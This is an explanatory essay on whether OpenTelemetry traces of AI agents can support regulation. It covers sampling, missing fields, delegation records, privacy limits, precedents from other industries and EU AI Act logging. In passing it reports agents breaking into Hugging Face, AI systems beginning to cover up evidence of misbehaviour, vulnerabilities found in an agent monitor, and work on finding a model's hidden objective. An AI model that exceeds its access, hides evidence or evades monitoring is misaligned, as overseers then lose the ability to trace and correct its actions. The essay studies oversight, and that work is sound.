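Companies often edit telemetry before storing it. Many use the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives telemetry from other programs, can change it, and passes it on. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) calls the output of an AI coding agent "a wall of text" and warns that it is expensive to store.

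A filter can delete a field from every span. If the shop deletes all tool arguments to protect its customers, f6's arguments field, which held the amount, will be missing, just as it would be if nobody had switched it on. The amount may still appear elsewhere, because the tool's result can repeat it and the messages sent to a model can include earlier tool calls and their results. To remove the amount reliably, the shop would need to filter all of these fields.

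A filter can also delete whole spans. If the shop drops every tool call shorter than half a second to reduce clutter, it loses c3, the 0.3-second call in which the refund agent read the email. No other span has c3 as its parent, so the trace shows no gap, and the agent seems never to have opened the email. If a filter removed e5 instead, f6 would still list e5 as its parent, and a careful reader would notice the missing step.

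Copies of the same trace can also differ in content. TrueFoundry sells a gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and the models they use. Wang describes a setting in this gateway that removes inputs and outputs from exported traces but keeps the token counts, timings and model details. An investigator who asks the outside monitoring vendor for the trace may therefore get less than the gateway could have supplied.

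### What sampling removes

Sampling removes whole traces, so if the shop keeps a random 10%, the trace of the kettle refund has a one in ten chance of being kept. But several programs may each record part of a trace and do their own sampling. If the refund agent, the payment agent and the software that reads the email each independently keep a random 10%, the chance that all three keep their part of the same refund is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

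Out of 1,000 refunds, about 271 would leave some record, because the chance that at least one program keeps its part is 1 − 0.9³. On average, only one of those records would be complete. The other 270 would be fragments, such as a payment with no record of who asked for it.

The programs can avoid this by sharing one decision about whether to keep each trace. The program that starts the trace chooses at random and writes its choice into the last two characters of the trace header, `01` for keep and `00` for discard. Each later program reads those characters and follows that choice. Every program still stores about 100 refunds out of 1,000, but they all store the same 100, so the trace of each stored refund is complete.

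Programs can also decide separately whether to keep a trace and reach the same decision, by calculating it from the trace's identifier, a random number that they all receive. For example, they can each keep a trace if the number falls in the lowest tenth of its range. If one program keeps the lowest half instead, it still keeps every trace that the others keep.

Neither method helps if the refund is among the 900 whose traces everyone discarded. Both methods also stop working at the payment company, because it starts its own trace. If the two companies independently keep a random 10% of their traces, they both keep their half of a refund's record only 1% of the time.

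The shop could use a sampling rule to keep the records of all its refunds instead of a random selection, but the rule has to run as tail sampling. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that instrumentation should supply at the start of a span for use in sampling rules. For a tool call, the list contains only the operation's name, so a rule applied at that moment can identify a tool call but may not be able to identify the tool. Head sampling usually happens even earlier, before the agent has chosen any tools.

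### Fields by default, on request and absent

The conventions have no standard field for some of what an investigator might want. For example, TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that a developer can use the agent's name, identifier and version to identify which software ran, but not who authorised it to act. In the table below, "by default" covers required, conditionally required and recommended fields, so some will be empty if the program did not have the value.

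| Part of the record | By default | On request | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Name, identifier, version, description | Developer's instructions, tool definitions | Who authorised it, and within what limits |
| Model call | Supplier, model requested, model that answered, settings, token counts | Prompts and replies | The model's private reasoning |
| Tool call | Tool's name, type and description, error type | Arguments and result | A separate field for the amount of money |
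| Document search | Identifier of the collection | Search text, documents found | Whether the documents were accurate |
| Order of steps | Start and end times, parent, trace identifier, status | Extra spans that developers add by hand | Steps that nobody instrumented |
| Text stored elsewhere | Nothing | The text, with a reference on the span | A standard format for the reference |

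## Four views of what these standards could do for regulators

With the default settings, the trace of the kettle refund doesn't include the amount paid or the name of the person who authorised it. People who want better oversight of AI agents disagree about how much this matters. Some would build regulation on telemetry anyway, because companies already collect it. Researchers who study delegation and incident reporting would use OpenTelemetry to carry the data but add fields designed for accountability. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own, puts more weight on independent investigators. Spain's data-protection authority has warned about keeping too much data.

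### Build on the telemetry companies already have

The case for reusing such records predates OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked how outsiders could learn who uses agents, and where, why and how. They assessed identifiers that show other parties they are dealing with an agent, live monitoring that can stop an action, and activity logs.

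An activity log records some of an agent's inputs and outputs, including its exchanges with tools. Investigators could use it to trace harm to its cause and to link the agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices. Chan and colleagues point out that frameworks for building agents already log certain actions, which would give a regulator a starting point. They do not mention OpenTelemetry.

They suggest that both the company running the agent and the company providing a tool could keep logs, because each sees something different. The Dublin shop's log would show how the payment company's answer affected the refund agent, and the payment company's log would show where the money went. Tool providers also have other reasons to keep logs, such as catching abuse.

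Chan and colleagues describe a route to regulation that starts with voluntary standards. Companies would try them and learn where logging is worth the effort, and lawmakers could later write the results into law. In the meantime, complying with a standard could count in a company's favour when a court decides how far it is liable for an agent it runs itself. US regulators can already treat compliance with some health-data standards as a reason for lower fines or fewer audits. The researchers do not urge immediate adoption of their measures, and ask for more work on the possible harms first.

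OpenTelemetry has since become roughly the kind of voluntary standard they had in mind, at least for logs. It works across vendors, so an authority could learn one format instead of one for each monitoring product. It also has daily users, unlike a format written only for regulators. If the payment agent stopped emitting spans, an engineer looking into slow refunds would probably notice within days, whereas a compliance log that nobody opens until an authority asks for it could be broken for a year without anyone noticing.

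*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with records made only for auditors. Before companies automated the work, staff preparing for a security audit typically spent more than a hundred hours taking screenshots and compiling documents. Any change to the system before the audit could make those documents out of date. Lists of a company's AI systems can also go out of date, because a developer can connect to a new model over a weekend without telling anyone.

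They propose software that reads the telemetry a company already sends to two monitoring products, LangSmith and Datadog, and registers any AI system it finds there. The software would not take in the text of prompts. Suppose a team at the Dublin shop built a second agent to hand out discount codes and never told the compliance department. The software would find the agent through its traces, but only if the team had instrumented it. Unregistered systems may well lack that instrumentation.

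*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that extends OpenTelemetry's conventions, checks what the agent does against safety rules, and computes a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the content. The platform then assembles packages of evidence matched to articles of the EU's AI Act, including those on logging and human oversight. An authority would still have to decide whether such a package satisfies the Act. The researchers work for the company behind Traccia, so they are not neutral on that question.

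They also concede that most companies' raw telemetry lacks structure, durability and cryptographic protection, and does not match the companies' own policies.

### Add a layer written for accountability

Naik and colleagues distinguish observability, which describes what a program did, from governance, which sets out what it may do. A span can accurately record that an agent paid £4,800 without showing that the clerk had allowed only £48.

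Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a design that would record both. They consider OpenTelemetry a useful existing tool, but share the concern that traces do not record delegated authority. In their design, each request from one program to another would therefore carry the trace's identifier, an identifier for the delegation, a link to the delegation it came from, the original purpose, and any conditions that apply. No agent could pass on more authority than it had received.

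In the refund case, the clerk's order would delegate authority to refund up to £48 for the kettle, and the refund agent could pass on all or part of it. When the payment agent tried to send £4,800, software could compare the amount with the limit and refuse. Even if the payment went through, the record would show which agent had exceeded its authority. This assumes that the limit reached the payment agent as £48. If the refund agent had also written the limit as `4800`, meaning pence, the payment would have passed the check.

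A separate layer would let a company treat the two kinds of record differently. For example, the shop might keep a random 10% of its traces but a short delegation record for every refund. With a separate layer, lawyers and officials, who play no visible part in OpenTelemetry's working groups, could also help define what counts as authority.

Specialists in incident reporting want more than traces for another reason. Ezell and colleagues ask for system documentation alongside logs, and programs do not normally emit it. Someone would also have to add a description of the resulting harm, since no span records whether the shop got its money back.

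Much of this layer has been proposed but not yet built. Sharma and Shah assess their draft by argument, without measurements, and had not yet published the follow-up documents that will contain many of the details. SARC, another proposed framework, has its own set of fields. If each proposal gains a few adopters, companies could have to choose between competing standards, as they once did with OpenTracing and OpenCensus. Engineers may also not notice when the delegation record breaks if they never need it to find a fault.

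### Send independent investigators

Even a complete record of the delegations would not show why the payment agent treated `4800` as pounds. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR argued in July 2026 that AI companies should systematically log cases in which agents act against people's intentions. It also argued that independent researchers should lead the investigations of the most serious cases, or at least review them in depth.

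METR wants investigators to establish what drove an agent's behaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced it. They would need complete transcripts and the ability to run the models in similar situations, question staff and search the training data. Someone investigating the kettle refund could do a little of this. She could give the payment agent's model the number `4800` a hundred times without a unit and a hundred times with the word "pence" after it, and count how often it ordered a payment in pounds. If the model never made the mistake, she would suspect the ordinary code around it.

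Independence matters as much as access, because the company under investigation usually holds the records and decides who sees them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two METR staff and a colleague spent six days at OpenAI, according to their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites reporting that OpenAI dictated the terms. Representative Casar's office objected that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" is no substitute for public release.

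People who hold this view still need good records. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat observability tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month it reported on a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities.

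METR designed its proposal for the worst cases, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Ordinary mistakes are probably far more common, but nobody will spend that long on one, so the record may be the only evidence an authority ever sees.

### Keep compulsory logging narrow

Chan and colleagues provide much of the argument against detailed logs as well as the argument for them. They reason that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents becomes information about the person. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through the company that runs them. A government or a company could abuse that access for surveillance.

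When they wrote, language model suppliers already offered business customers services that did not log prompts or replies. Google's version kept them for 72 hours. A law requiring months of detailed logs would end such offers for the systems it covered.

Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, raises this concern in its guidance *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, a law firm's summary, explains that keeping lots of data "just in case" can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets companies collect personal data only for specified purposes and only as much as those purposes require. The summary adds that logging helps with audits, but that excessive logging can itself become intrusive monitoring.

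The clerk might be the person most exposed in the refund case. A rule meant to establish liability would probably require each trace to include the name of whoever made the request. Her manager could then work out how many refunds she handled each hour and when she took her breaks. Content capture would also expose the agent's supplier, whose instructions to the agent might describe how it spots fraud.

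Keeping more records would also add expense. If the shop now keeps a random 10% of its traces, it would have to store ten times as many to keep them all. Requiring it to keep the text of prompts and replies would add to the expense, and someone would have to protect all of those records from theft.

The Spanish guidance does not oppose records in general, however. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, points out in *Digital Regulation* that a company that cannot reconstruct where data has travelled will find it hard to show that it complied with those principles. The shop, for instance, would need some record that the customer's email went to a model supplier.

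Chan and colleagues would limit the exposure by controlling how much each outsider can see. An authority might receive only totals, or records without names. It would have to show a compelling need before it got anything that identified a user. They also note that live monitoring can flag or block an action without storing it. For example, the shop could stop every refund larger than the original price without keeping any text.

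How much a company has to record could also depend on the size of the transaction. Chan and colleagues cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets and collects identifying information about traders above a set threshold. A similar rule for shops might require full records only for refunds above £1,000, which would include the kettle refund. But if an agent wrongly turned down a thousand small refunds, the rule would leave those customers without full records to support a complaint.

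### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbered NIST AI 800-4, describes what makes it hard to monitor AI systems after release. It draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The attendance figures for the workshops add up to 216, though the text also gives a total of over 250.

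Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, and the speakers are anonymous. NIST chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops, and participants suggested some of the papers. The resulting list of problems that people in the field recognise is useful, but it doesn't reliably show how common each one is.

Rao and colleagues discuss fragmented logging in only a short paragraph. Participants found it difficult to log activity in distributed infrastructure, where the parts of one system run separately, and the papers describe trouble collecting and combining the logs. Elsewhere in the report, one participant asks for a common layer for security and monitoring across providers.

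This supports the case for building on OpenTelemetry, since context propagation exists to join records from separate programs. Yet OpenTelemetry was about six years old when the participants complained, so having a shared format available had not solved their problem. However, they met before version 1.37 of the conventions introduced many of the current names for model calls and agents. Another participant said that teams calculate their metrics differently for each use of AI, which makes it hard to build common tools. A standard set of spans would not make those calculations consistent.

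The findings on incidents are more discouraging, because they suggest that a better format will not be enough. Participants asked how companies could share incidents across the industry, and said that companies lack incentives to report them. They also complained that current monitoring depends heavily on which incidents reach the news. The papers add that there is no central body to report to, and that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria.

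A common list of fields, like the one specialists in incident reporting want, would help with the differing criteria, but it would not give companies a reason to report embarrassing mistakes. Getting them to report those would probably require a legal duty or some reward.

A participant lent support to METR's position by asking, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Rao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The team without access to the training data failed, and a log of a deployed agent's actions would not contain that data.

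The report also contains some support for narrow logging. Participants mentioned the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring" and noted that much of the relevant information is proprietary. According to one of the papers, activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent. The report has little on delegation, although it notes that the use of agent identifiers is not yet standardised or mature.

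### Where the views part

Evidence could help settle much of the disagreement. Lawmakers would have to be able to cite OpenTelemetry to build regulation on it, but its agent conventions are still changing. If a law can refer only to something fixed, the required fields may have to go in a separate document, which would suit those who want an accountability layer.

They also need to know whether a trace contains enough information for an incident report. If the default fields are enough, a second layer adds cost for little gain. But if reports depend on the text of prompts and tool calls, every company with a duty to report will have to store the material that creates the greatest privacy risk.

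The parent links in a trace show which program called which. For a company that runs all its own agents, this may be close enough to showing who is answerable, but it may not be once agents from several companies pass work to one another.

A perfect trace is also useless to an authority that cannot obtain it or has nobody who can read it. If the company can refuse access or choose the investigators, improving the trace's fields will make little difference, and lawmakers would do more good by giving outsiders a right to the evidence.

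Some of what investigators want to know, such as how training shaped a model's behaviour, may not appear in any record of the agent at work. The more of this information is missing, the less investigators gain from very detailed logs, which still expose information about customers and staff. METR and the people who want narrow logging could then support much the same law, one that requires modest records for everyone and allows deep access after the worst incidents.

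## What happened when other industries had to keep standard records

Airliners have long had to record a set list of measurements on every flight, and independent investigators take over the recordings after a crash. Regulators have also imposed standard records on car makers, share traders and listed companies, with more mixed results than in aviation.

### Flight recorders and protected reporting

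US airlines may not fly a jet or turboprop airliner without an approved digital flight data recorder. The rule, in eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, lists the measurements that the recorder must keep. PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)* gives five measurements for 1958 (altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and time) and at least 88 today, covering the last 25 hours of flight. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, added to the list in stages and required fewer measurements for older aircraft. Its 1987 amendments required 6, 11 or 17, depending on when the aircraft was certified or built.

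The FAA writes the list, but a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. The Board cannot fine anyone or change the rules itself. EU countries must also have a permanent, independent investigating authority. Under international rules, these bodies work to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

Pilots have particular reason to worry about the cockpit voice recorder because it could be used to watch them at work. According to Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, which reprints the US rules, the FAA does not use voice recordings to fine people or act against their licences. A court can still order disclosure if a fair trial requires it.

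Even in aviation, recordings are sometimes lost or incomplete. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time, and because it held only two hours of audio, it recorded over the incident. Both recorders on the Jeju Air jet that crashed in South Korea that December stopped about four minutes before impact.

Dangerous mistakes in aviation usually don't cause a crash, so the EU requires people to report them even when no crash occurs. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) gives pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others 72 hours to report any type of occurrence that appears on an official list, and their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the rules have applied since November 2015, and countries exchange the reports through a European Central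 Repository.

The regulation pairs this duty with "just culture", the principle that employers and authorities should not punish people for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk, according to the text reproduced in imibo's *European Union Regulations*. When the European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years, it found that people were sending more and better reports, but that countries had trouble putting just culture into practice.

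Participants in NIST's workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report AI incidents. Aviation deals with this by legally requiring reports and protecting the people who make them. In the refund case, a similar rule would let the clerk or a developer report the £4,800 payment without fear of dismissal, but it wouldn't change what the shop owes. But aviation also investigates causes separately from blame, and using a single trace for both incident reports and liability would remove that separation. If the shop expects the other side's lawyers to read its traces, it has a reason to record less.

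### Event data recorders in cars

A car's event data recorder is a small memory, usually in the airbag controller. It continually records readings such as speed, braking and throttle position, overwriting all but the last few seconds. If a crash exceeds a set threshold, the recorder saves those readings.

Car makers were already fitting event data recorders by choice when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) standardised them. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) set uniform requirements for how accurate the data should be, how well it should survive a crash and how investigators could retrieve it. Fitting a recorder remained voluntary, but any recorder in a car built from September 2012 had to meet these requirements.

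At first the recorders had to keep five seconds of readings, taken twice a second. In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to study how much time investigators needed, and the study found that five seconds of readings often missed what a driver did before a crash at a junction, such as rolling past a stop sign. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the period to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, so the recorder would keep about 200 readings for each measurement instead of about 10.

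NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per car. Manufacturers replied that they would need more memory and larger backup power supplies, and that they might have to disable some recorders until they could redesign them, which would have been legal because the rule covers only cars that have a recorder. The agency agreed to more time in *Event Data Recorders* (2026), moving the start from September 2027 to September 2028 and giving most manufacturers until 2031 to convert all their cars. A road safety group objected that over 99% of new vehicles already had recorders and needed only minor changes.

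A law that required companies to use OpenTelemetry's format *if* they traced their agents would have the same weakness. The Dublin shop could comply by turning its traces off. The EU closed this gap for cars with Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, which made recorders compulsory in new car models from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024.

The two systems also protect drivers differently. Under a 2015 US law, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others may read it only in listed cases. For example, safety researchers can use it if they do not disclose who owned the car. The EU bars recorders from storing anything that could identify the car or its owner, and lets authorities use the data only to research and analyse accidents.

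Neither solution fits an agent trace very well. A car usually has one owner, but the trace of the kettle refund contains information about the clerk, the customer, the shop and the payment agent's supplier, any of whom might claim some control over it. Removing every identity would protect the clerk, but the record would then no longer show who authorised the payment.

Nineteen years after US regulators first standardised car recorder data, they had improved the detail on what the car did but had not added a field for whether a person or an automated system was driving. A group from the engineering body IEEE had asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for recording this, but NHTSA declined, partly because Congress had asked only about the length of the recording.

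### The Consolidated Audit Trail for share trading

On 6 May 2010, US shares suddenly lost nearly $1 trillion in value and recovered most of it the same day. Better Markets' *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a letter from a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, names this crash as the reason for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Officials took almost five months to publish their account of the crash.

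The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the SEC, which regulates US share markets, had plenty of records but in different systems. It could ask brokers for records of completed trades, but these left out orders that traders had changed or cancelled. Other systems covered only some markets. Staff who tried to combine the data sometimes found that two sources had no field in common, as with the shop's trace and the payment company's.

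In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single system to track orders. Exchanges and brokers now report to it when they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out. Each firm gives the order an identifier, and the central system links these identifiers into what the SEC calls a "daisy chain". The result is much like a trace, except that the law requires the links to continue from one company to the next.

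#### Twelve years and a much larger bill

The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, with deadlines in 2017, 2018 and 2019. The exchanges missed them, so in 2020 the SEC added financial penalties for further delay. The exchanges finished the trading database by the end of 2021, but defects delayed a second database, which covered customers and their accounts. The exchanges declared the whole system complete on 15 July 2024, twelve years after the SEC's order.

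That was more than 270 days past the final deadline, which triggered the maximum penalty. According to the SEC's *Notice of a Request for Exemption from Certain Provisions* (2026), the system cost about $490 million between January 2022 and July 2024, and the penalty would stop the exchanges and FINRA from charging brokers their two-thirds share. In August 2026, the exchanges and FINRA asked to recover about $261 million anyway, arguing that most of the money had paid for the database that was on time.

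The SEC had expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA first budgeted over $248 million for 2025, then about $156 million for 2026, after the SEC had relaxed some requirements. At the end of 2024, CAT LLC, the company they set up to run the system, owed them $772 million in loans, according to its *Financial Statements* (2026).

Much of the increase came from the volume of data. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but in 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events. Forecasts of the cost of storing agent traces could be wrong for a similar reason, since a request that produces six spans with today's agent could produce sixty with its replacement.

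#### Who pays and whose names are stored

Brokers pay most of the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) but have no vote on the committee that runs it. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release*, the exchanges and FINRA set the budget, which takes effect unless the SEC objects. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm that has to pay, calls the funding "a historic debacle" in its *2025 CAT Funding Proposal* (2025) and adds that firms spent billions more on their own systems.

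A federal appeals court struck down the funding rules in July 2025 because the SEC had not properly justified how it divided the fees. The SEC approved similar rules in March 2026, and Citadel Securities and a trade association challenged them eight days later.

Even the basis for the fees is disputed. They depend on the number of shares traded, with a large discount for shares not listed on an exchange. In its funding order, the SEC reports Citadel's calculation that buying 1,000 exchange-listed shares at $0.50 would cost 50 times as much in fees as buying 2,000 unlisted shares at $5. FINRA objected that the number of shares traded is a poor guide to the cost of the data. Charging by the message instead could have shifted more of the cost to firms that constantly post prices. For agents, a fee per span would give companies a reason to record less.

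The customer database drew separate objections over privacy. SIFMA, a securities industry association, complained in *Government in the Dark* (2024) that the system held personal information on investors "regardless of whether they are breaking any rules". In February 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) raised concerns about personal data and security, and praised the SEC for cutting back. The SEC had dropped the requirement for social security numbers in 2020 and for most names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it let the exchanges delete the customer details already stored. The exchanges had spent about $99 million on the database in the two and a half years before they finished it, which was only eighteen months earlier.

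Regulators can still follow one customer's trades, because the system gives each customer a code. They have to ask a broker for the customer's name. A similar design could protect the refund clerk. Her code would appear in every trace, and the shop would reveal her name only when an authority had a reason to ask.

SEC staff used the system's data to uncover an alleged scheme in which a man traded ahead of his associate's employer, making at least $47 million. The system also records cancelled orders, which traders can use to mislead others about demand. These benefits may explain why the SEC's chairman wants to keep the system's technology but replace its governance. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Atkins (2026) told staff to draft a rule under which firms would report to the SEC or a body it appoints, using the current infrastructure and reporting specifications.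 He expects the change to take until late 2027.

### XBRL and companies' own tags

XBRL, an open format for company accounts, has the history closest to OpenTelemetry's. Charles Hoffman, an accountant, began work on it in 1998. The US accountants' professional body backed him, and a consortium published the first version in 2000. The SEC began accepting XBRL accounts from companies that volunteered in 2005, then made the format compulsory in stages from 2009, starting with about 500 of the largest companies.

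A company attaches a tag to each figure, such as the standard tag for revenue, along with the period and the unit. Software can then collect the revenue of thousands of companies without anyone reading their reports. The consortium maintains the format, and the body that sets US accounting standards maintains the list of tags. The SEC publishes the files, and anyone can download them for free.

*Does It Add Up?* (Debreceny et al., 2010) checked the arithmetic in about 400 of the first compulsory filings and found errors in roughly a quarter of them. Companies often gave a number the wrong sign, so software would add a cost where it should subtract one. The printed accounts could still be correct, and the SEC did not require auditors to check the tags. Many investors kept using the printed version, so companies had little reason to notice a bad tag.

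Companies could also invent tags for items missing from the standard list. *Flex or Break?* (Debreceny et al., 2011) found that about 40% of the invented tags it studied duplicated a standard one. If one company uses the standard tag for a cost and another invents its own for the same cost, software that compares the companies will treat the two as unrelated. SEC staff reported in 2014 that large companies had reduced their use of invented tags, but smaller ones had not.

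When the EU adopted XBRL for listed companies' annual reports, it required companies to link each tag they invented to the standard tag closest in meaning. OpenTelemetry's maintainers could require something similar. If the shop's developers named an attribute `kettle_refund_total`, a link to a standard field for money would let an outsider's software find it. XBRL's rule that every number needs a unit would also help, because the refund agent could not have passed on `4800` without one.

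### How far the precedents apply to agents

The table uses the US rules for flight recorders, cars and company accounts.

| Record | Who wrote the format | Who has to use it | Who holds the data | Who may read it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | Regulators, alongside international standards | Airlines | The airline, then investigators after a crash | Investigators, and courts in some cases | Recordings overwritten or cut short |
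| Event data recorders | NHTSA | Makers that choose to fit one | The car, on its owner's behalf | The owner, and others in listed cases | Makers won a delay after warning they might disable recorders |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Exchanges and FINRA, under SEC rules | Exchanges and brokers | A central system run by FINRA's affiliate | The SEC, exchanges and FINRA | Years of delay, high costs, disputes over fees and personal data |
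| XBRL | A consortium, with tags from the accounting standards body | Companies that file accounts with the SEC | The SEC | Anyone | Wrong signs and needless invented tags |
| OpenTelemetry for agents | Volunteers and vendors' employees | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | The company running the agent, and often its vendors | Whoever the company allows or the law entitles | Names keep changing, and key details are missing by default |

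The flight recorder is the most familiar of these precedents and probably the most misleading. Altitude means the same thing on every aircraft, and manufacturers need approval to change an airliner's design, so regulators could agree on a short list of measurements and add to it over decades. An agent's steps are open-ended. The same `execute_tool` span can record reading an email or sending £4,800, and the shop might change the agent's model, tools or instructions every week. US car makers, by contrast, will have taken 16 years from when Congress raised the question to fully adopt a longer recording period.

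Crashes are also easy to detect, so an airbag controller can save its data when a car hits something. But the kettle refund registered as a success in every program involved. Someone has to keep the trace before anyone knows that it matters, or decide in advance which refunds count as suspicious.

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a better guide to following an action from one company to another, but its designers had two advantages. An order can go through only a few kinds of event, and brokers have to register with the SEC, so officials know who should be reporting. By contrast, any shop can start using an agent without telling an authority.

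XBRL handles variety better because companies can add their own tags to a common core. But its users prepare accounts for publication a few times a year and have time to correct them, whereas agents produce telemetry all day, and most of it is private.

Regulators could still borrow aviation's fixed list if they applied it to an agent's most consequential actions and left open what to record about the steps before them. Every refund has an amount, a currency, a recipient and someone who authorised it, however the agent reached its decision and whichever model it used. A compulsory record of those four facts and the authorised limit would have exposed the difference between £48 and £4,800. Investigators would still need the rest of the trace to find out where an amount in pence was treated as pounds.

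## Whether law can rest on a specification that keeps changing

The EU already requires companies to keep logs for some AI systems. Lawmakers left most of the detail to standards bodies, which have not finished writing it.

### What the AI Act requires of logs

The AI Act's logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor how it performs in use.

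The Act lists specific log contents for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, which can pick a wanted person's face out of a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. The Act prescribes no fields for an agent's tool calls, its memory or the authority passed to it, so the provider must decide which of these are relevant and what to record about them.

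Deployers must keep system-generated logs for at least six months if those logs are under their control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the period.

None of these articles mentions sampling. Suppose the Dublin shop also uses an agent to rank job applicants, and keeps a random 10% of its traces. It would have no record of how the agent treated nine applicants out of ten, which is hard to reconcile with Article 12. It is less clear whether the shop would breach the six-month duty, because that duty covers logs that the system has generated. With head sampling, the shop could argue that the missing logs were never generated. Tail sampling would weaken that argument, because the spans exist before the shop discards them.

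### Which agents need logs, and from when

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that affects the safety of products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

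*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in the first group. The National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The agent that ranks job applicants will therefore need logs from December 2027. The refund agent works in none of these fields, so the Act does not require the shop to log the kettle refund.

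Some agents in the listed fields will also be exempt. A provider can document why its system poses no significant risk of harm, though an authority may ask to see that assessment. Older systems don't have to meet the new duties until their design changes significantly. For example, a provider that sells the first copy of its applicant-ranking agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting them. Suppliers often replace the model inside an agent, and it is not obvious whether that would count as a significant change. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

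The amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that testing bodies use to specify which kinds of system they are competent to assess, but it adds no logging rules for agents.

The EU said one of its main reasons for the delay was that the standards were late. Companies would have had to meet the duties without an agreed way to do so, and lawmakers expected that to be expensive.

### The two standards on AI logging

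Two standards are meant to supply that account. ISO/IEC 24970 comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft from their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 sets out the technical side of logging and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. ISO and CEN divide the work this way under a 1991 agreement to avoid writing the same standard twice. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents that supply part of its requirements, so a company following the European standard would need both.

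Under the European draft, providers decide how long to keep logs by first considering the harm their system could do. If the harm would be irreversible, they must keep logs long enough for someone to identify it and trace its source, which might take much longer than six months. Harm here means injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Property damage counts only if it can lead to one of those, so the £4,800 probably would not.

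Under CEN's draft, the logs also have to show enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working like the version that went on sale, and within its intended purpose. The applicant-ranking agent's logs might pass that test without naming the manager who told it to reject everyone over 50. When the draft introduces the idea of an event, its examples include temperature readings, processor load and changes in accuracy, but not tool calls.

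The international draft matches an agent's activity more closely. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version put to a vote that November, lets a user's request and its outcome each trigger a log entry. It lists hand-overs between AI systems as a possible source of log data and allows an outside observability platform to do the logging. A company could therefore use OpenTelemetry traces to meet much of the standard, provided it recorded the required information.

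VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists that information. Much of it concerns errors, including error codes, failed operations and recovery attempts. Logs also need details such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy rules permit, user identifiers. Since no program in the kettle refund reported an error, the error fields would be empty.

#### An information model without a data format

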